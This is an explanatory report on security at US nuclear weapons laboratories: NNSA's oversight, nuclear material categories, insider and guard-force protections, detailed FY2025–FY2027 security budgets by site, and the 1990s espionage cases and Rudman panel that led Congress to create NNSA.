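# Safeguards and security budgets at US nuclear weapons laboratories

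## What do the weapons laboratories protect, and from whom?

Three government-owned laboratories design US nuclear warheads and vouch for the existing ones: Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and Sandia National Laboratories, whose main site is in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They hold weapon designs that other states would like to copy, and each has at some time held enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The government calls the protection of these designs and materials "safeguards and security". Safeguards, in the strict sense, means controlling and counting the nuclear material. Security covers guards, fences, vaults, background checks and the handling of secrets.

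### Who owns the sites and who runs them

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, has overseen them since 2000. Congress set up NNSA after the espionage cases of the 1990s. The agency also oversees the factories and test sites that make up the rest of the weapons complex. NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which explains the agency's budget request to Congress, lists eight main laboratories, plants and sites.

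Los Alamos and Livermore design the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia engineers most of the other parts, including the mechanisms that arm the weapon and keep it from going off by accident. The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, so much of the laboratories' work is checking that ageing weapons would still function.

The plants make, assemble and take apart the hardware. Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes enriched uranium, and Pantex, near Amarillo, Texas, assembles and dismantles warheads. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina supplies tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts a warhead's yield, and the Kansas City campus makes non-nuclear parts. The eighth site, in Nevada, runs experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

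Los Alamos blurs this division because it is a factory as well as a laboratory. Its workers make pits, the plutonium cores that set off a warhead, in Plutonium Facility 4 (PF-4). They made the first W87-1 pit fit for the stockpile in October 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*. Congress has required at least 30 pits a year by 2030, according to KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026). Livermore studies plutonium and certifies designs but makes no pits for the stockpile.

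Almost nobody who works at these sites is a federal employee. Each site is run by a company or consortium, called the management and operating contractor, and together the contractors employ about 60,000 people. NNSA supervises each site through a field office there. Because contractors run the sites, the government has to write its security requirements into their contracts and then check that they are met. It can cut a contractor's award fee, the part of its pay that depends on performance, and fine a contractor for mishandling classified information.

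On 16 October 2026, NNSA proposed a $196,350 penalty against Mission Support and Test Services, the company that runs the Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* (2026). NNSA gave one of the four violations its highest severity rating, which it reserves for actual harm to national security or a high potential for it. Officials have not said what information was involved or whether anyone unauthorized saw it, and the company can contest the findings.

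### Nuclear material and its four categories

US law defines "special nuclear material" as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and anything else that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator, adds to the list. A few kilograms of metal could be made into a bomb, while a gram in a laboratory sample mainly needs to be accounted for. DOE therefore bases the level of protection on how much material there is and how easily a thief could turn it into a weapon, which it calls "attractiveness".

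The Department of Energy set the current rules in *Safeguards and Security Program*, an order it approved in August 2026. Assembled weapons and test devices are Category I whatever they weigh. The thresholds for other material are as follows, in kilograms of plutonium or of the uranium-235 contained in the material.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
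| Plutonium metal, including pits | 2 or more | 0.4 to 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | under 0.2 |
| Plutonium oxides and other high-grade forms | 6 or more | 2 to 6 | 0.4 to 2 | under 0.4 |
| Low-grade plutonium | none | 16 or more | 3 to 16 | under 3 |
| Uranium-235 in metal | 5 or more | 1 to 5 | 0.4 to 1 | under 0.4 |
| Uranium-235 in oxides and other high-grade forms | 20 or more | 6 to 20 | 2 to 6 | under 2 |
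| Uranium-235 in low-grade forms | none | 50 or more | 8 to 50 | under 8 |

When a room holds plutonium in different forms, DOE combines them to set the category, counting a kilogram of plutonium in oxide as a third of a kilogram in metal. A room with 1.2 kg of plutonium metal and 3 kg of plutonium as oxide therefore holds the equivalent of 2.2 kg of metal, which is Category I, although either lot alone would be Category II. A similar rule, "roll-up", covers material in separate places. If the attackers that a site must plan for could carry several small lots to one spot and finish their task there, the site has to base its protection on the total.

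Why does Category I drive cost? In its *Final Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement for Enhanced Plutonium Facility Utilization* (2026), NNSA puts the link plainly: the category sets the level of guard force and the infrastructure that a site needs. The reasoning behind it comes out in testimony by Robin Nazzaro, a director at the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress. Nazzaro (2004), in *Nuclear Security*, described three goals that DOE sets for its defences, depending on the material:

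- Where intruders might build a crude nuclear device on the spot, guards may have to stop them before they lay hands on the material ("denial of access").
- Where they might steal a weapon or test device, guards must stop them before they finish the job ("denial of task").
- Where they want to carry off material, guards must keep them from leaving the site and retake it ("containment with recapture").

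Keeping intruders from ever touching the plutonium is more expensive than catching thieves at the gate, which leaves guards some minutes to respond. That protection requires heavily armed officers close by at every hour, since the site cannot wait for the local police, and barriers that slow an attack long enough for the officers to arrive.

Of the three laboratories, only Los Alamos holds Category I material today. Pits count as plutonium metal, so a pit production line quickly passes the two-kilogram threshold. Los Alamos was also one of two sites that NNSA named to receive the larger holdings it removed from Livermore. Nazzaro listed all three laboratories as Category I sites in 2004, but Sandia gave up its holdings in 2008. Livermore's plutonium building, which was Category I for more than 50 years, has operated at Category III since the end of 2012. Y-12 and Pantex remain Category I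 sites.

In May 2026 NNSA decided to move Livermore part of the way back, raising the building to Category II so that researchers could use more plutonium in their experiments. The agency's *Amended Record of Decision for the Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) provides for new security construction and about 245 more staff, both guards and operating personnel. NNSA expects the change to take about five years. The building's total plutonium limit stays the same, but people may use more in a single work area, and that alone requires more protection.

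### Secrets, networks and people

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies weapon design information as Restricted Data, a category that also covers the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of special nuclear material. Theft of this information can be harder to detect than theft of plutonium because copying a drawing leaves the original in place. The owner may learn of the loss years later or never. The department's rules allow for this uncertainty by defining a security "violation" as an event in which a loss or compromise happened or officials suspect one. An "infraction" is a breach of procedure that could have led to a loss or compromise.

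Much of this information now sits on computer networks that join the sites. NNSA recently opened a cloud service, built with Amazon Web Services, that can process data classified as Secret/Restricted Data and connects laboratories, plants and production sites, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*. The service gives designers and manufacturers common tools, but an intruder or a dishonest user might reach more information than on separate systems. How much more depends on internal partitions that NNSA does not describe publicly.

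Laboratory staff are both an asset to protect and a possible threat. The laboratories need scientists and engineers whose knowledge no document fully captures, and a foreign intelligence service may try to recruit them. These people are also best placed to do harm.

### The adversaries, and the defence meant for each

DOE plans its defences against a classified description of likely attackers, called the design basis threat. According to Nazzaro, as of 2004 it covered terrorists, criminals, "psychotics", disgruntled employees, violent activists and spies, as well as insiders, meaning anyone with authorised and unescorted access to a facility. Terrorist groups were generally the most demanding adversary, and planners routinely assumed that an insider would be helping them. Nazzaro's list does not include hackers, who would now rank near the top.

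The defence against terrorists is physical. Nazzaro described layers of sensors, barriers, hardened buildings and vaults, and a protective force with automatic weapons and body armour. Each site tests these defences through vulnerability assessments, which combine expert judgement (including that of US Special Forces), computer simulations and force-on-force exercises, in which mock terrorists attack and the guards try to stop them. An equation with classified values then compares the attackers' capabilities with the strength of the defence and yields a risk level of high, medium or low.

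None of that stops an employee with a badge, so the first defence against insiders is the security clearance. Federal investigators look into a person's past, and DOE decides whether to grant access to classified information or special nuclear material. Q, the higher of DOE's two clearances, can give access to the most sensitive design data and to Category I material, but holders also need a work reason for each piece of information they see. Because a clearance is based mostly on what someone has already done, it is weakest against a person who changes afterwards.

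For the most sensitive jobs, DOE adds the Human Reliability Program, which covers people who handle, guard or transport Category I material or work on nuclear explosives. Each year they go through a medical and psychological assessment, a supervisor's review and a security review, and they also take random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor with doubts about someone can take that person off the work at once. The program costs money and takes up working time, and DOE now tells contractors to enrol only the minimum number of people needed for effective operations.

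Material accounting guards against the insider who gets past all of this. The system tracks plutonium and enriched uranium down to the gram. Each site divides its buildings into "material balance areas", each with its own account and custodian, and periodically takes a physical inventory to check the books. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023), an order that the 2026 rules replaced, bars people from being the sole auditor of information they are responsible for. At Category I and II facilities, it also keeps the accountants independent of the people who run operations. It makes sites identify look-alike material that a thief could leave in place of the real thing. The weak point is measurement, because every weighing has some error and a thief who took a little at a time could keep the losses within it. The department therefore requires measurements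 precise enough to detect theft.

Protecting against spies requires counterintelligence, the work of finding out which foreign services are interested in a laboratory, whom they are approaching and who may have agreed to help. This overlaps with security clearances but starts with the foreign service rather than the employee. DOE also screens foreign nationals who visit for unclassified work, and it checks whether a contractor is under foreign ownership or influence before letting it handle classified information. Cybersecurity staff defend against hackers, and NNSA pays them from a different budget line from the guards.

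Anti-nuclear activists have a long history of trespassing at weapons sites, usually to be seen and arrested, and trespass law deals with them well enough afterward. But a guard at the fence has only seconds to tell a demonstrator from the scout of an armed group. The department requires each site to write rules of engagement that are based on "hostile intent" and set conditions for deadly force. A federal official and government lawyers must approve these rules.

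### How money reaches a site

Security planning at NNSA sites starts from the design basis threat. Each contractor analyses how well its defences would hold up against that threat, then writes a site security plan that sets out how the site will protect its material, secrets and buildings. The contractor submits the plan to a designated federal official for approval. It also has to document the guards and equipment it needs and work out the funding for them.

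NNSA weighs these needs against its other priorities and proposes an amount in the President's yearly budget request. Congress decides what to appropriate. Most of the security money comes from the Weapons Activities appropriation, which also pays for the warheads. Within it, the Defense Nuclear Security line covers guards, barriers, clearances and material accounting. Cybersecurity shares a line with information technology, and the convoys that move weapons and material between sites have their own. A separate appropriation covers the federal staff who supervise the contractors. In its *Weapons Activities* chapter for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, NNSA asks for nearly all of the money to stay available until spent, so that sites need not rush to use it by year's end. NNSA then passes the funds to the contractor, which hires the guards and buys the cameras.

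Congress may appropriate less than the security plans call for. A site can then add guards by reassigning them from other duties, or curtail operations until it can protect them better. Otherwise the risk remains, and a federal official must formally accept it or pass the decision upward. The department does not let contractors make that choice.

Once the federal official approves the plan, it binds the contractor with the force of a DOE order, and the government can fine the contractor for breaches that involve classified information or special nuclear material. The plan matters more than it used to because the 2026 order, which replaced eight older ones, moved away from uniform requirements towards what the department calls risk-based security, partly to control costs. For example, the 2023 order required every Category I and II site to run a combined test of guards, barriers and accounting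 at least once a year, while the new one lets the site's own plan determine how the contractor tests its guards. Older requirements stay in force in existing contracts until the parties change them, so the sites will adopt the new approach at different times.

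## How much is spent on security today, and on what?

In fiscal year 2026 (FY2026) Congress gave NNSA $1,245.4m for Defense Nuclear Security, its main security line. For FY2027 NNSA has asked for $1,305.8m, 4.8% more. Adding cybersecurity and the armed convoys that carry weapons and nuclear material brings the FY2026 total to about $2,051m and the FY2027 request to about $2,343m. Some further costs are in other accounts, and outside customers pay a small part.

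### The main security line

NNSA divides Defense Nuclear Security as follows, in millions of dollars not adjusted for inflation.

| Line | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | Change, FY2026 to FY2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective forces | 544.7 | 666.0 | 689.1 | +3.5% |
| Physical security systems | 190.1 | 235.4 | 251.4 | +6.8% |
| Information security | 72.1 | 80.0 | 62.3 | −22.2% |
| Personnel security | 63.6 | 76.8 | 83.0 | +8.1% |
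| Material control and accountability | 53.4 | 63.8 | 65.0 | +1.9% |
| Operations and planning | 106.2 | 123.4 | 155.0 | +25.6% |
| Construction | 54.0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| Total | 1,084.1 | 1,245.4 | 1,305.8 | +4.8% |

More than half of the money goes to guards. NNSA has over 2,200 protective force officers, so the FY2026 figure is about $300,000 per officer, including training, weapons, ammunition and vehicles. The cost is high partly because posts need guards day and night. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even before allowing for leave and training. The budget therefore also rises with wages. NNSA lists higher labour rates among its reasons for the FY2027 increase, and it expects the protective forces to cost $770.1m by FY2031.

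The physical security systems budget line covers sensors, cameras, access controls, barriers, explosive-detection dogs and a centre of expertise at Sandia. NNSA says that some of the equipment is well past its design life and that a revitalization programme replaces the systems most likely to fail.

Two projects add to the cost. The first replaces Argus, an ageing alarm system that Livermore manages centrally, with a new system called Caerus at sites that hold Category I material. The second is defence against drones, which can fly over fences and barriers. NNSA is updating its existing counter-drone equipment and buying new types, which it tests on a dedicated range at Idaho National Laboratory. It also plans to connect Caerus to the counter-drone systems.

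Information security, which covers guidance on what to classify, searches for listening devices and the control of classified documents and objects, is the only line that shrinks. NNSA wants to cut it by $17.8m in FY2027 and a little further in FY2028, before raising it to $68.2m by FY2031. The agency explains only its increases, so the reason for this cut is unclear. It may have moved some of the work to operations and planning, which gains $31.6m, but it describes no such transfer. If the work is being reduced rather than moved, the cut would fall on the part of the budget that deals most directly with stolen secrets.

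Operations and planning accounts for more than half of the net FY2027 increase. The line covers some office overhead, such as budgeting and replies to auditors, but it also pays for site security plans, vulnerability assessments, much of the testing, and investigations of whether contractors are under foreign influence. Without that work, NNSA would have little idea whether its guards and sensors were adequate.

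The two remaining budget lines mainly address insider threats. Personnel security covers clearance decisions at each site, badges, the Human Reliability Program and the vetting of foreign visitors. Material control and accountability pays for measuring and counting plutonium and uranium, and for accounting software that other DOE sites also use. This work costs about a tenth as much as guarding the material.

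The construction money in FY2025 went to a project at Y-12 to reduce the area that needs the heaviest protection. NNSA plans no further construction within Defense Nuclear Security through FY2031. It expects the program's total budget to grow about 2% a year after FY2027, reaching $1,413.4m in FY2031.

### Security spending by site

NNSA attributes the FY2027 increase partly to new work: pit production at Los Alamos and at a plant under construction at Savannah River, expansion at Kansas City, and preparations to open the Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12. The figures in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) support this explanation better for some sites than for others. The table below gives Defense Nuclear Security funding in millions of dollars, and its last two columns compare that funding with DOE's total spending at each site.

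| Site | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | All DOE funding, FY2026 | Security share, FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 144.5 | 156.3 | 160.7 | 5,125.3 | 3.1% |
| Livermore | 91.7 | 100.6 | 103.0 | 2,646.5 | 3.8% |
| Sandia | 93.2 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 3,205.3 | 3.0% |
| Y-12 | 266.1 | 219.4 | 227.6 | 2,423.5 | 9.1% |
| Pantex | 174.7 | 180.2 | 180.0 | 1,182.3 | 15.2% |
| Nevada | 136.1 | 141.9 | 147.8 | 849.1 | 16.7% |
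| Kansas City | 37.1 | 39.8 | 52.2 | 1,589.6 | 2.5% |
| Savannah River | 9.9 | 131.1 | 153.5 | 3,429.7 | 3.8% |

The three laboratories together received $352.1m in FY2026, which is 28% of Defense Nuclear Security funding. Los Alamos, the only one of them with Category I material, received $56m more than Livermore and $61m more than Sandia. Security is still a smaller share of its budget than of Livermore's, because DOE also gave Los Alamos $1,272m that year for plutonium work. Pantex received only 15% more security money than Los Alamos, but security's share of its budget is five times as high because the rest of its budget is small. A low share therefore does not mean light protection, since the share depends on how much other work DOE funds at the site.

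For FY2027, DOE wants to raise plutonium spending at Los Alamos by 84%, to $2,334m, but security spending there by only 2.8%. Pit production therefore does not seem to be raising security costs much, probably because the pit building, PF-4, already needs Category I protection and each additional pit adds little to the cost of guarding it. The new work affects security spending more at Savannah River, which would get another $22.3m, and Kansas City, which would get another $12.4m. These two sites account for over half of the total security increase.

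Livermore's request rose only 2.4%, but DOE published it in April 2026, a month before NNSA decided to raise the laboratory's plutonium building to Category II. The cost of that change should appear in later budgets.

The biggest change in the table came a year earlier, when Savannah River's security money from NNSA rose from $9.9m in FY2025 to $131.1m in FY2026. Over the same period, security money from DOE's environmental cleanup programme, provided through its Savannah River office, fell from $170.0m to $70.6m. DOE does not give a reason in the tables, but much of the funding seems to have moved from the cleanup account to NNSA's. Across both accounts, security spending at Savannah River rose by about $22m.

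The national total for Defense Nuclear Security grew by $161m, or 15%, between FY2025 and FY2026. Savannah River's jump makes up three-quarters of that increase, so the 15% greatly overstates the amount of new protection.

### Costs outside the main line

Several other accounts pay for security in whole or in part. The amounts are again in millions of dollars.

| Account | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
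|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 331.1 | 356.6 | 449.6 |
| Secure Transportation Asset (convoys) | 354.2 | 448.8 | 587.1 |
| Federal Salaries and Expenses (all NNSA federal staff) | 500.0 | 525.0 | 577.1 |
| Specialized Security Activities | 377.0 | 441.0 | 471.1 |
| Recovered from outside customers | 48.7 | 51.2 (requested) | 52.6 |

Cybersecurity funding would grow by 26% in FY2027, five times as fast as funding for Defense Nuclear Security. Each laboratory's share is hard to tell because DOE reports cybersecurity and ordinary information technology together at site level. For the two combined, Livermore received $84.4m from this account in FY2026, Sandia $63.0m and Los Alamos, which has the largest guard bill of the three, $40.8m.

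The Secure Transportation Asset's convoys use modified trucks escorted by armed federal agents, while contractor officers guard the sites. NNSA reports that the service has not lost any cargo since it began in 1974.

Much of the FY2027 increase is for vehicles. NNSA is requesting $195.8m for the Mobile Guardian Transporter, a new secure trailer whose first unit is due in FY2029, and $64.0m to replace an aircraft that is about 40 years old. It also plans two prototype vehicles to protect moving convoys from drones. NNSA also has trouble keeping agents, and in 2026 it gave them a 10% pay supplement on top of a 3.8% raise for law enforcement officers. The account covers both freight and protection, and any split between them would be arbitrary because a hardened trailer serves both purposes.

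Counterintelligence spending is harder to identify because none of NNSA's security budget lines carries that name. The closest candidate is Specialized Security Activities, which DOE funds through its Washington headquarters and a separate defence account. DOE lists the amount without describing what it buys, and it may include activities unrelated to the weapons laboratories, so the $2,051m total above excludes it.

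That total also leaves out Federal Salaries and Expenses, which the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview* puts at $525.0m for FY2026. Only a fraction of that account is security spending, because it also pays the people who oversee warhead programmes and construction.

The laboratories also do work for outside customers, such as other federal agencies, which DOE calls Strategic Partnership Projects. These customers pay a share of the site's normal security costs and pay separately for anything unusual, such as dedicated guards for a long exercise. NNSA expected to recover $51.2m in FY2026, including $26.9m at Sandia, $12.5m at Livermore and $5.0m at Los Alamos.

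Adding these sums raises Sandia's security spending from $95.2m to about $122m, which moves it ahead of Livermore at about $113m. The direct appropriation therefore understates the cost of protection by more than a fifth at Sandia, but by only about 3% at Los Alamos.

### The civilian laboratories

DOE's Office of Science oversees ten laboratories that do mostly unclassified research in fields such as physics, materials and biology. It requested $202.5m for their safeguards and security in FY2027, a little over half of what NNSA requested for its three weapons laboratories.

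The gap between individual laboratories can be much wider. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, about 40 miles from Livermore, has $8.0m for security in FY2026, or 0.8% of its $1,034m in DOE funding. Livermore has two and a half times Berkeley's funding and more than twelve times its security budget. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the largest of the ten, has $31.7m for security, or 1.4%. DOE has kept security funding at Berkeley, Oak Ridge and several of the others flat in dollar terms from FY2025 through the FY2027 request, which amounts to a cut after inflation.

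As a share of funding, though, the civilian and weapons laboratories are closer than the Berkeley comparison suggests. The $202.5m is 3.2% of the FY2027 request for the ten civilian laboratories, while the three weapons laboratories would spend 2.6% on Defense Nuclear Security. The civilian figure includes $97.3m that the Department of Energy does not assign to any site, and without it the share drops to about 1.7%. Neither comparison is exact, because the weapons laboratories pay for cybersecurity from a separate budget line and the unassigned civilian money could include some cybersecurity spending.

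Civilian work can also be expensive to protect. Idaho National Laboratory, a reactor research centre funded by DOE's nuclear energy office, has $158.6m for sitewide security in FY2026, slightly more than Los Alamos receives from Defense Nuclear Security. Its security share is 9.4%, close to Y-12's. Security costs seem to depend more on what a site holds than on whether its mission is military.

### What Congress has done with the FY2027 request

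Congress had not enacted an FY2027 appropriation for NNSA by 14 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Until a full-year bill passes, agencies usually run on stopgap funding at about the previous year's rate. For Defense Nuclear Security, that would mean an annual rate of roughly $1,245m, with little room to start new projects.

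The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill in May that would give Weapons Activities $22.07bn, which is 20% less than the $27.44bn NNSA requested but 8% more than in FY2026. The committee cited limited resources and noted that NNSA had $2.61bn not yet committed to contracts or other spending. The bill would not cut the request for Stockpile Management, which maintains and modernizes warheads, so the rest of Weapons Activities would get about a quarter less than requested, though the cuts may not be spread evenly. The Congressional Research Service lists no separate figure for Defense Nuclear Security. The Senate Appropriations Committee had not produced a bill by mid-July.

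The armed services committees, which authorize spending but do not provide the money, backed amounts closer to the request. The House committee supported $27.59bn for Weapons Activities and the Senate committee about $27.02bn, but the appropriators do not have to match either figure.

A 2025 tax law gave NNSA an extra $3,885m for weapons work, including construction and repairs. NNSA shows none of it going to Defense Nuclear Security, cybersecurity or the convoys, so it cannot count on this money to make up any shortfall in security.

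The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would extend NNSA's legal authority to counter drones so that it covers certain convoy operations, and would require quarterly briefings on drones that enter the airspace around nuclear weapons sites. House appropriators asked for a briefing on counter-drone capabilities and encouraged NNSA to consider trials of systems that detect wireless intrusions.

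## How did the espionage cases of the 1990s lead to a new agency?

Congress created NNSA in October 1999, seven months after *The New York Times* reported that China had stolen warhead secrets from Los Alamos. Investigators never established that the secrets came from Los Alamos or any other laboratory, but the case for a new agency rested mostly on two decades of findings that DOE guarded its secrets badly and rarely fixed the faults its own inspectors reported.

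### The walk-in document and the W88

In 1995 an informant gave a US intelligence agency a copy of a classified Chinese report on American nuclear warheads. Officials called it the "walk-in" document because the informant came to them unasked. According to *Assessments*, a chapter of a 1999 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the document described technical characteristics of seven US thermonuclear warheads in varying detail. One was the W88, which the Navy carries on its Trident II submarine missiles.

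The document was good evidence that China held classified warhead data, some of it still highly sensitive in 1999, but poor evidence of where China had got it. Key information on the W88 had been available since at least 1983 to many military and civilian offices and private contractors, as well as to the laboratories. The informant's motives were also in doubt. A congressional committee later reported that the CIA believed Chinese intelligence had sent him, and nobody has explained publicly why a spy service would reveal its own success. The board did not settle when or why the document was written, or why it reached the United States.

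Despite these doubts, the inquiry narrowed early. DOE's intelligence office began it with limited help from the FBI, which later took over. As of June 1999 the government had opened only one investigation. It covered one of the seven warheads, one group of possible sources (bomb designers at the laboratories) and a four-year period, although the leaks could have started as early as 1982. With that scope, the inquiry could hardly have found a culprit outside the laboratories. The board wanted it widened, and a later Justice Department review criticized DOE's role much more harshly.

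### Wen Ho Lee

Investigators came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who wrote weapons simulation codes at Los Alamos. The laboratory dismissed him on 8 March 1999, two days after the *Times* story. Investigators then searched his computer files and unexpectedly found that he had copied large amounts of classified weapons codes and data from the secure computer system to an open one. From there he had copied them to portable tapes, several of which the FBI never recovered.

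In April 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson confirmed that someone had moved classified codes to an unclassified system at Los Alamos. DOE had known for years that an employee could do this. In 1986, its inspectors warned that users at one weapons laboratory could move a classified file to the open part of a computer system without detection, according to *Management and Planning*, a chapter of a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

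A federal grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts in December 1999. Many alleged that he had meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country, but prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to China. He spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. The case weakened when an FBI agent admitted that some of his testimony against Lee had been wrong. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the rest. Judge James Parker sentenced him to time served and apologised to him for the conditions of his detention. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid about $1.6m to settle his lawsuit over leaks about him.

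The case against Wen Ho Lee, which did most to bring about the new agency, proved a serious breach of security rules but not espionage. Lee said he had thrown the missing tapes away, and his reasons for making them are still disputed.

Another scientist, Peter Lee (no relation), did admit to passing secrets. He had worked at both Livermore and Los Alamos, and in 1997 he pleaded guilty to giving Chinese scientists classified information about laser fusion research during a visit in 1985. He spent a year in a halfway house. His case attracted far less attention, and the information he gave them did not concern the W88.

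### The Cox Report and its critics

Congress had set up a select committee in 1998, under the California Republican Christopher Cox, mainly to investigate sales of satellite and missile technology to China. The committee added nuclear espionage late in its work. It finished a classified report in January 1999 and published a declassified version on 25 May. The bipartisan committee unanimously concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven warheads, including every type then deployed on US long-range missiles. It also claimed that the thefts had given China design information "on a par with our own".

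Critics mostly accepted that China had spied and had obtained something of value, but they questioned what China could do with it. A group of specialists at Stanford University, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, published an assessment in December 1999 that found factual errors in the report and conclusions that went beyond its evidence. A country that knows a warhead's weight, dimensions and yield still needs drawings, materials and manufacturing methods to build one. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, argued that China had little reason to copy an American warhead when it could deploy smaller ones that it had designed and tested itself.

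The intelligence agencies' damage assessment, from April 1999, fell between these positions. The agencies judged that espionage had probably sped up China's development of future weapons by steering its designers away from dead ends. They could not separate the contribution of spying from that of open publications, contacts with foreign scientists and China's own research, and they did not know whether China had any blueprints. Rudman's panel endorsed this assessment. It rejected claims that China had learned very little and claims that China had nearly duplicated the W88, and it complained of "simplification and hyperbole" from both Congress and the executive branch.

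President Clinton requested an investigation on 18 March, more than two months before the public version of the Cox Report appeared, so he was responding to the classified version, the press coverage of Lee, or both. The Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999) describes the request as a response to the report. The public version came out while Congress was deciding what to do, and it kept up the pressure for reform.

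### What the Rudman panel found

Clinton gave the task to his intelligence advisory board. Its chairman, the former Republican senator Warren Rudman, appointed a panel that included Sidney Drell, a physicist who had long advised the government on weapons. In 90 days the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses and visited the three laboratories as well as Pantex and Oak Ridge. The panel presented its report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), in June.

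The panel's main complaint was that nobody was clearly in charge. Until Richardson reorganised the department that spring, Sandia answered to nine DOE security organisations. When panel members asked senior officials whom they reported to, the usual answer was "It depends." Eleven field offices with about 6,000 staff stood between the laboratories and Washington, and headquarters had nearly 5,000 more. For comparison, the panel pointed to the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and runs US spy satellites and had about 250 contract officers managing more than 1,000 contracts, worth tens of billions of dollars in total.

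DOE had repeatedly received the same warnings about security at the laboratories. The General Accounting Office alone had issued 32 reports on the subject in 19 years, with nearly 50 recommendations, according to Government Executive's *Scathing report details neglect at DOE labs* (1999). DOE's own audits found that it was slow to fix even simple faults. One site took 45 months to repair a doorknob that had stuck open and gave access to a sensitive area. Another took 35 months just to write the work order for a new lock. Officials took 31 months to deal with 2,750 unclassified terminals connected to a classified network.

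People faced few consequences for failures like these. A 1998 review found that, short of cancelling a whole contract, DOE had no adequate way to reward or punish contractors for their daily security work. Officials who disliked a reform could also wait for its sponsor to leave, since DOE had had nine secretaries in 22 years. A task force under Secretary James Watkins recommended changes in 1990, and Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up more in 1996, but both efforts faded after the two men left. Even after President Clinton ordered stronger counterintelligence in February 1998, more than a year passed before the laboratories received a plan.

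The panel also blamed the laboratories' scientific culture, which it thought arrogant about rules written by people who did not understand the work. This is the weakest part of its diagnosis, because the panel acknowledged that its witnesses did not agree on how to define that culture, and it relied on interviews with unnamed officials. *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, reports that Drell told the Senate every scientist he knew at the laboratories had a strong sense of patriotism.

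The panel was more cautious in its conclusions about spying than in those about management. It believed that DOE had lost sensitive weapons information to espionage, but found that the record in most cases supported "plausible inferences" about who had leaked what, and that the damage might never be known. Even if every theft had happened elsewhere, the problems with locks, terminals and missing documents would still have needed attention.

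### The two options

The panel proposed taking the weapons work out of DOE's ordinary chain of command and offered two ways to do it. The first was a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, whose director would report only to the Energy Secretary. The panel's models were the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which is part of the Commerce Department. The second was an independent agency reporting to the president, like NASA. Members debated the choice at length and declined to state a preference.

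The two versions of the proposed agency shared much of their design. The director would serve at least five years, to outlast changes of administration. The agency would have its own lawyers, inspector general, personnel office, security chief and counterintelligence chief, and Congress would give it a separate budget so that DOE could not spend the money on something else. Contractors would still run the laboratories, but the regional and site offices would lose all authority over them.

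Federal officials had considered an independent weapons agency in 1976, and in the 1980s Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had tried to move the laboratories to the Defense Department. Rudman's panel firmly opposed that transfer. The espionage scandal gave the idea of a separate weapons agency the political support it had lacked.

The evidence that either structure would improve security was weak. The panel called the previous 20 years "a controlled experiment of a sort", in which NASA and the Pentagon's research agency had combined good science with respectable security. But those agencies had different secrets and staff, and NASA had no warhead designs. The panel conceded that satellite contractors and weapons laboratories do different work. It also warned that reorganization would almost certainly not be enough without a change in attitudes.

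### How Congress turned the proposal into NNSA

The Senate first added a provision creating an "Agency for Nuclear Stewardship", the panel's name for the new body, to an intelligence bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy*. The final version went into the defence authorisation act for FY2000, which Clinton signed on 5 October 1999. Congress chose the semi-autonomous option, under which staff and contractors of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) take direction from its administrator, and from the Energy Secretary acting through the administrator, but from no other DOE official. The act required the agency to have its own chiefs of security and counterintelligence. It also allowed DOE to fine contractors for security violations, which partly addressed the lack of accountability that the panel had described.

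Congress departed from the panel's plan in several ways. It gave the first administrator a term of three years instead of five, left DOE's inspector general responsible for the new agency, and kept the site offices.

The semi-autonomous model drew objections from opposite directions. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs* argued that, after three decades of failure, the weapons work should leave DOE altogether. The conservative think tank could cite Richardson's own admission that the department had neglected laboratory security since the 1970s. State attorneys general and environmental groups worried that a more separate agency would escape the department's safety and environmental oversight. Some scientists feared that tighter security would cut the laboratories off from outside research. Drell replied that the model would preserve those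 contacts and that a country could have both good science and good security.

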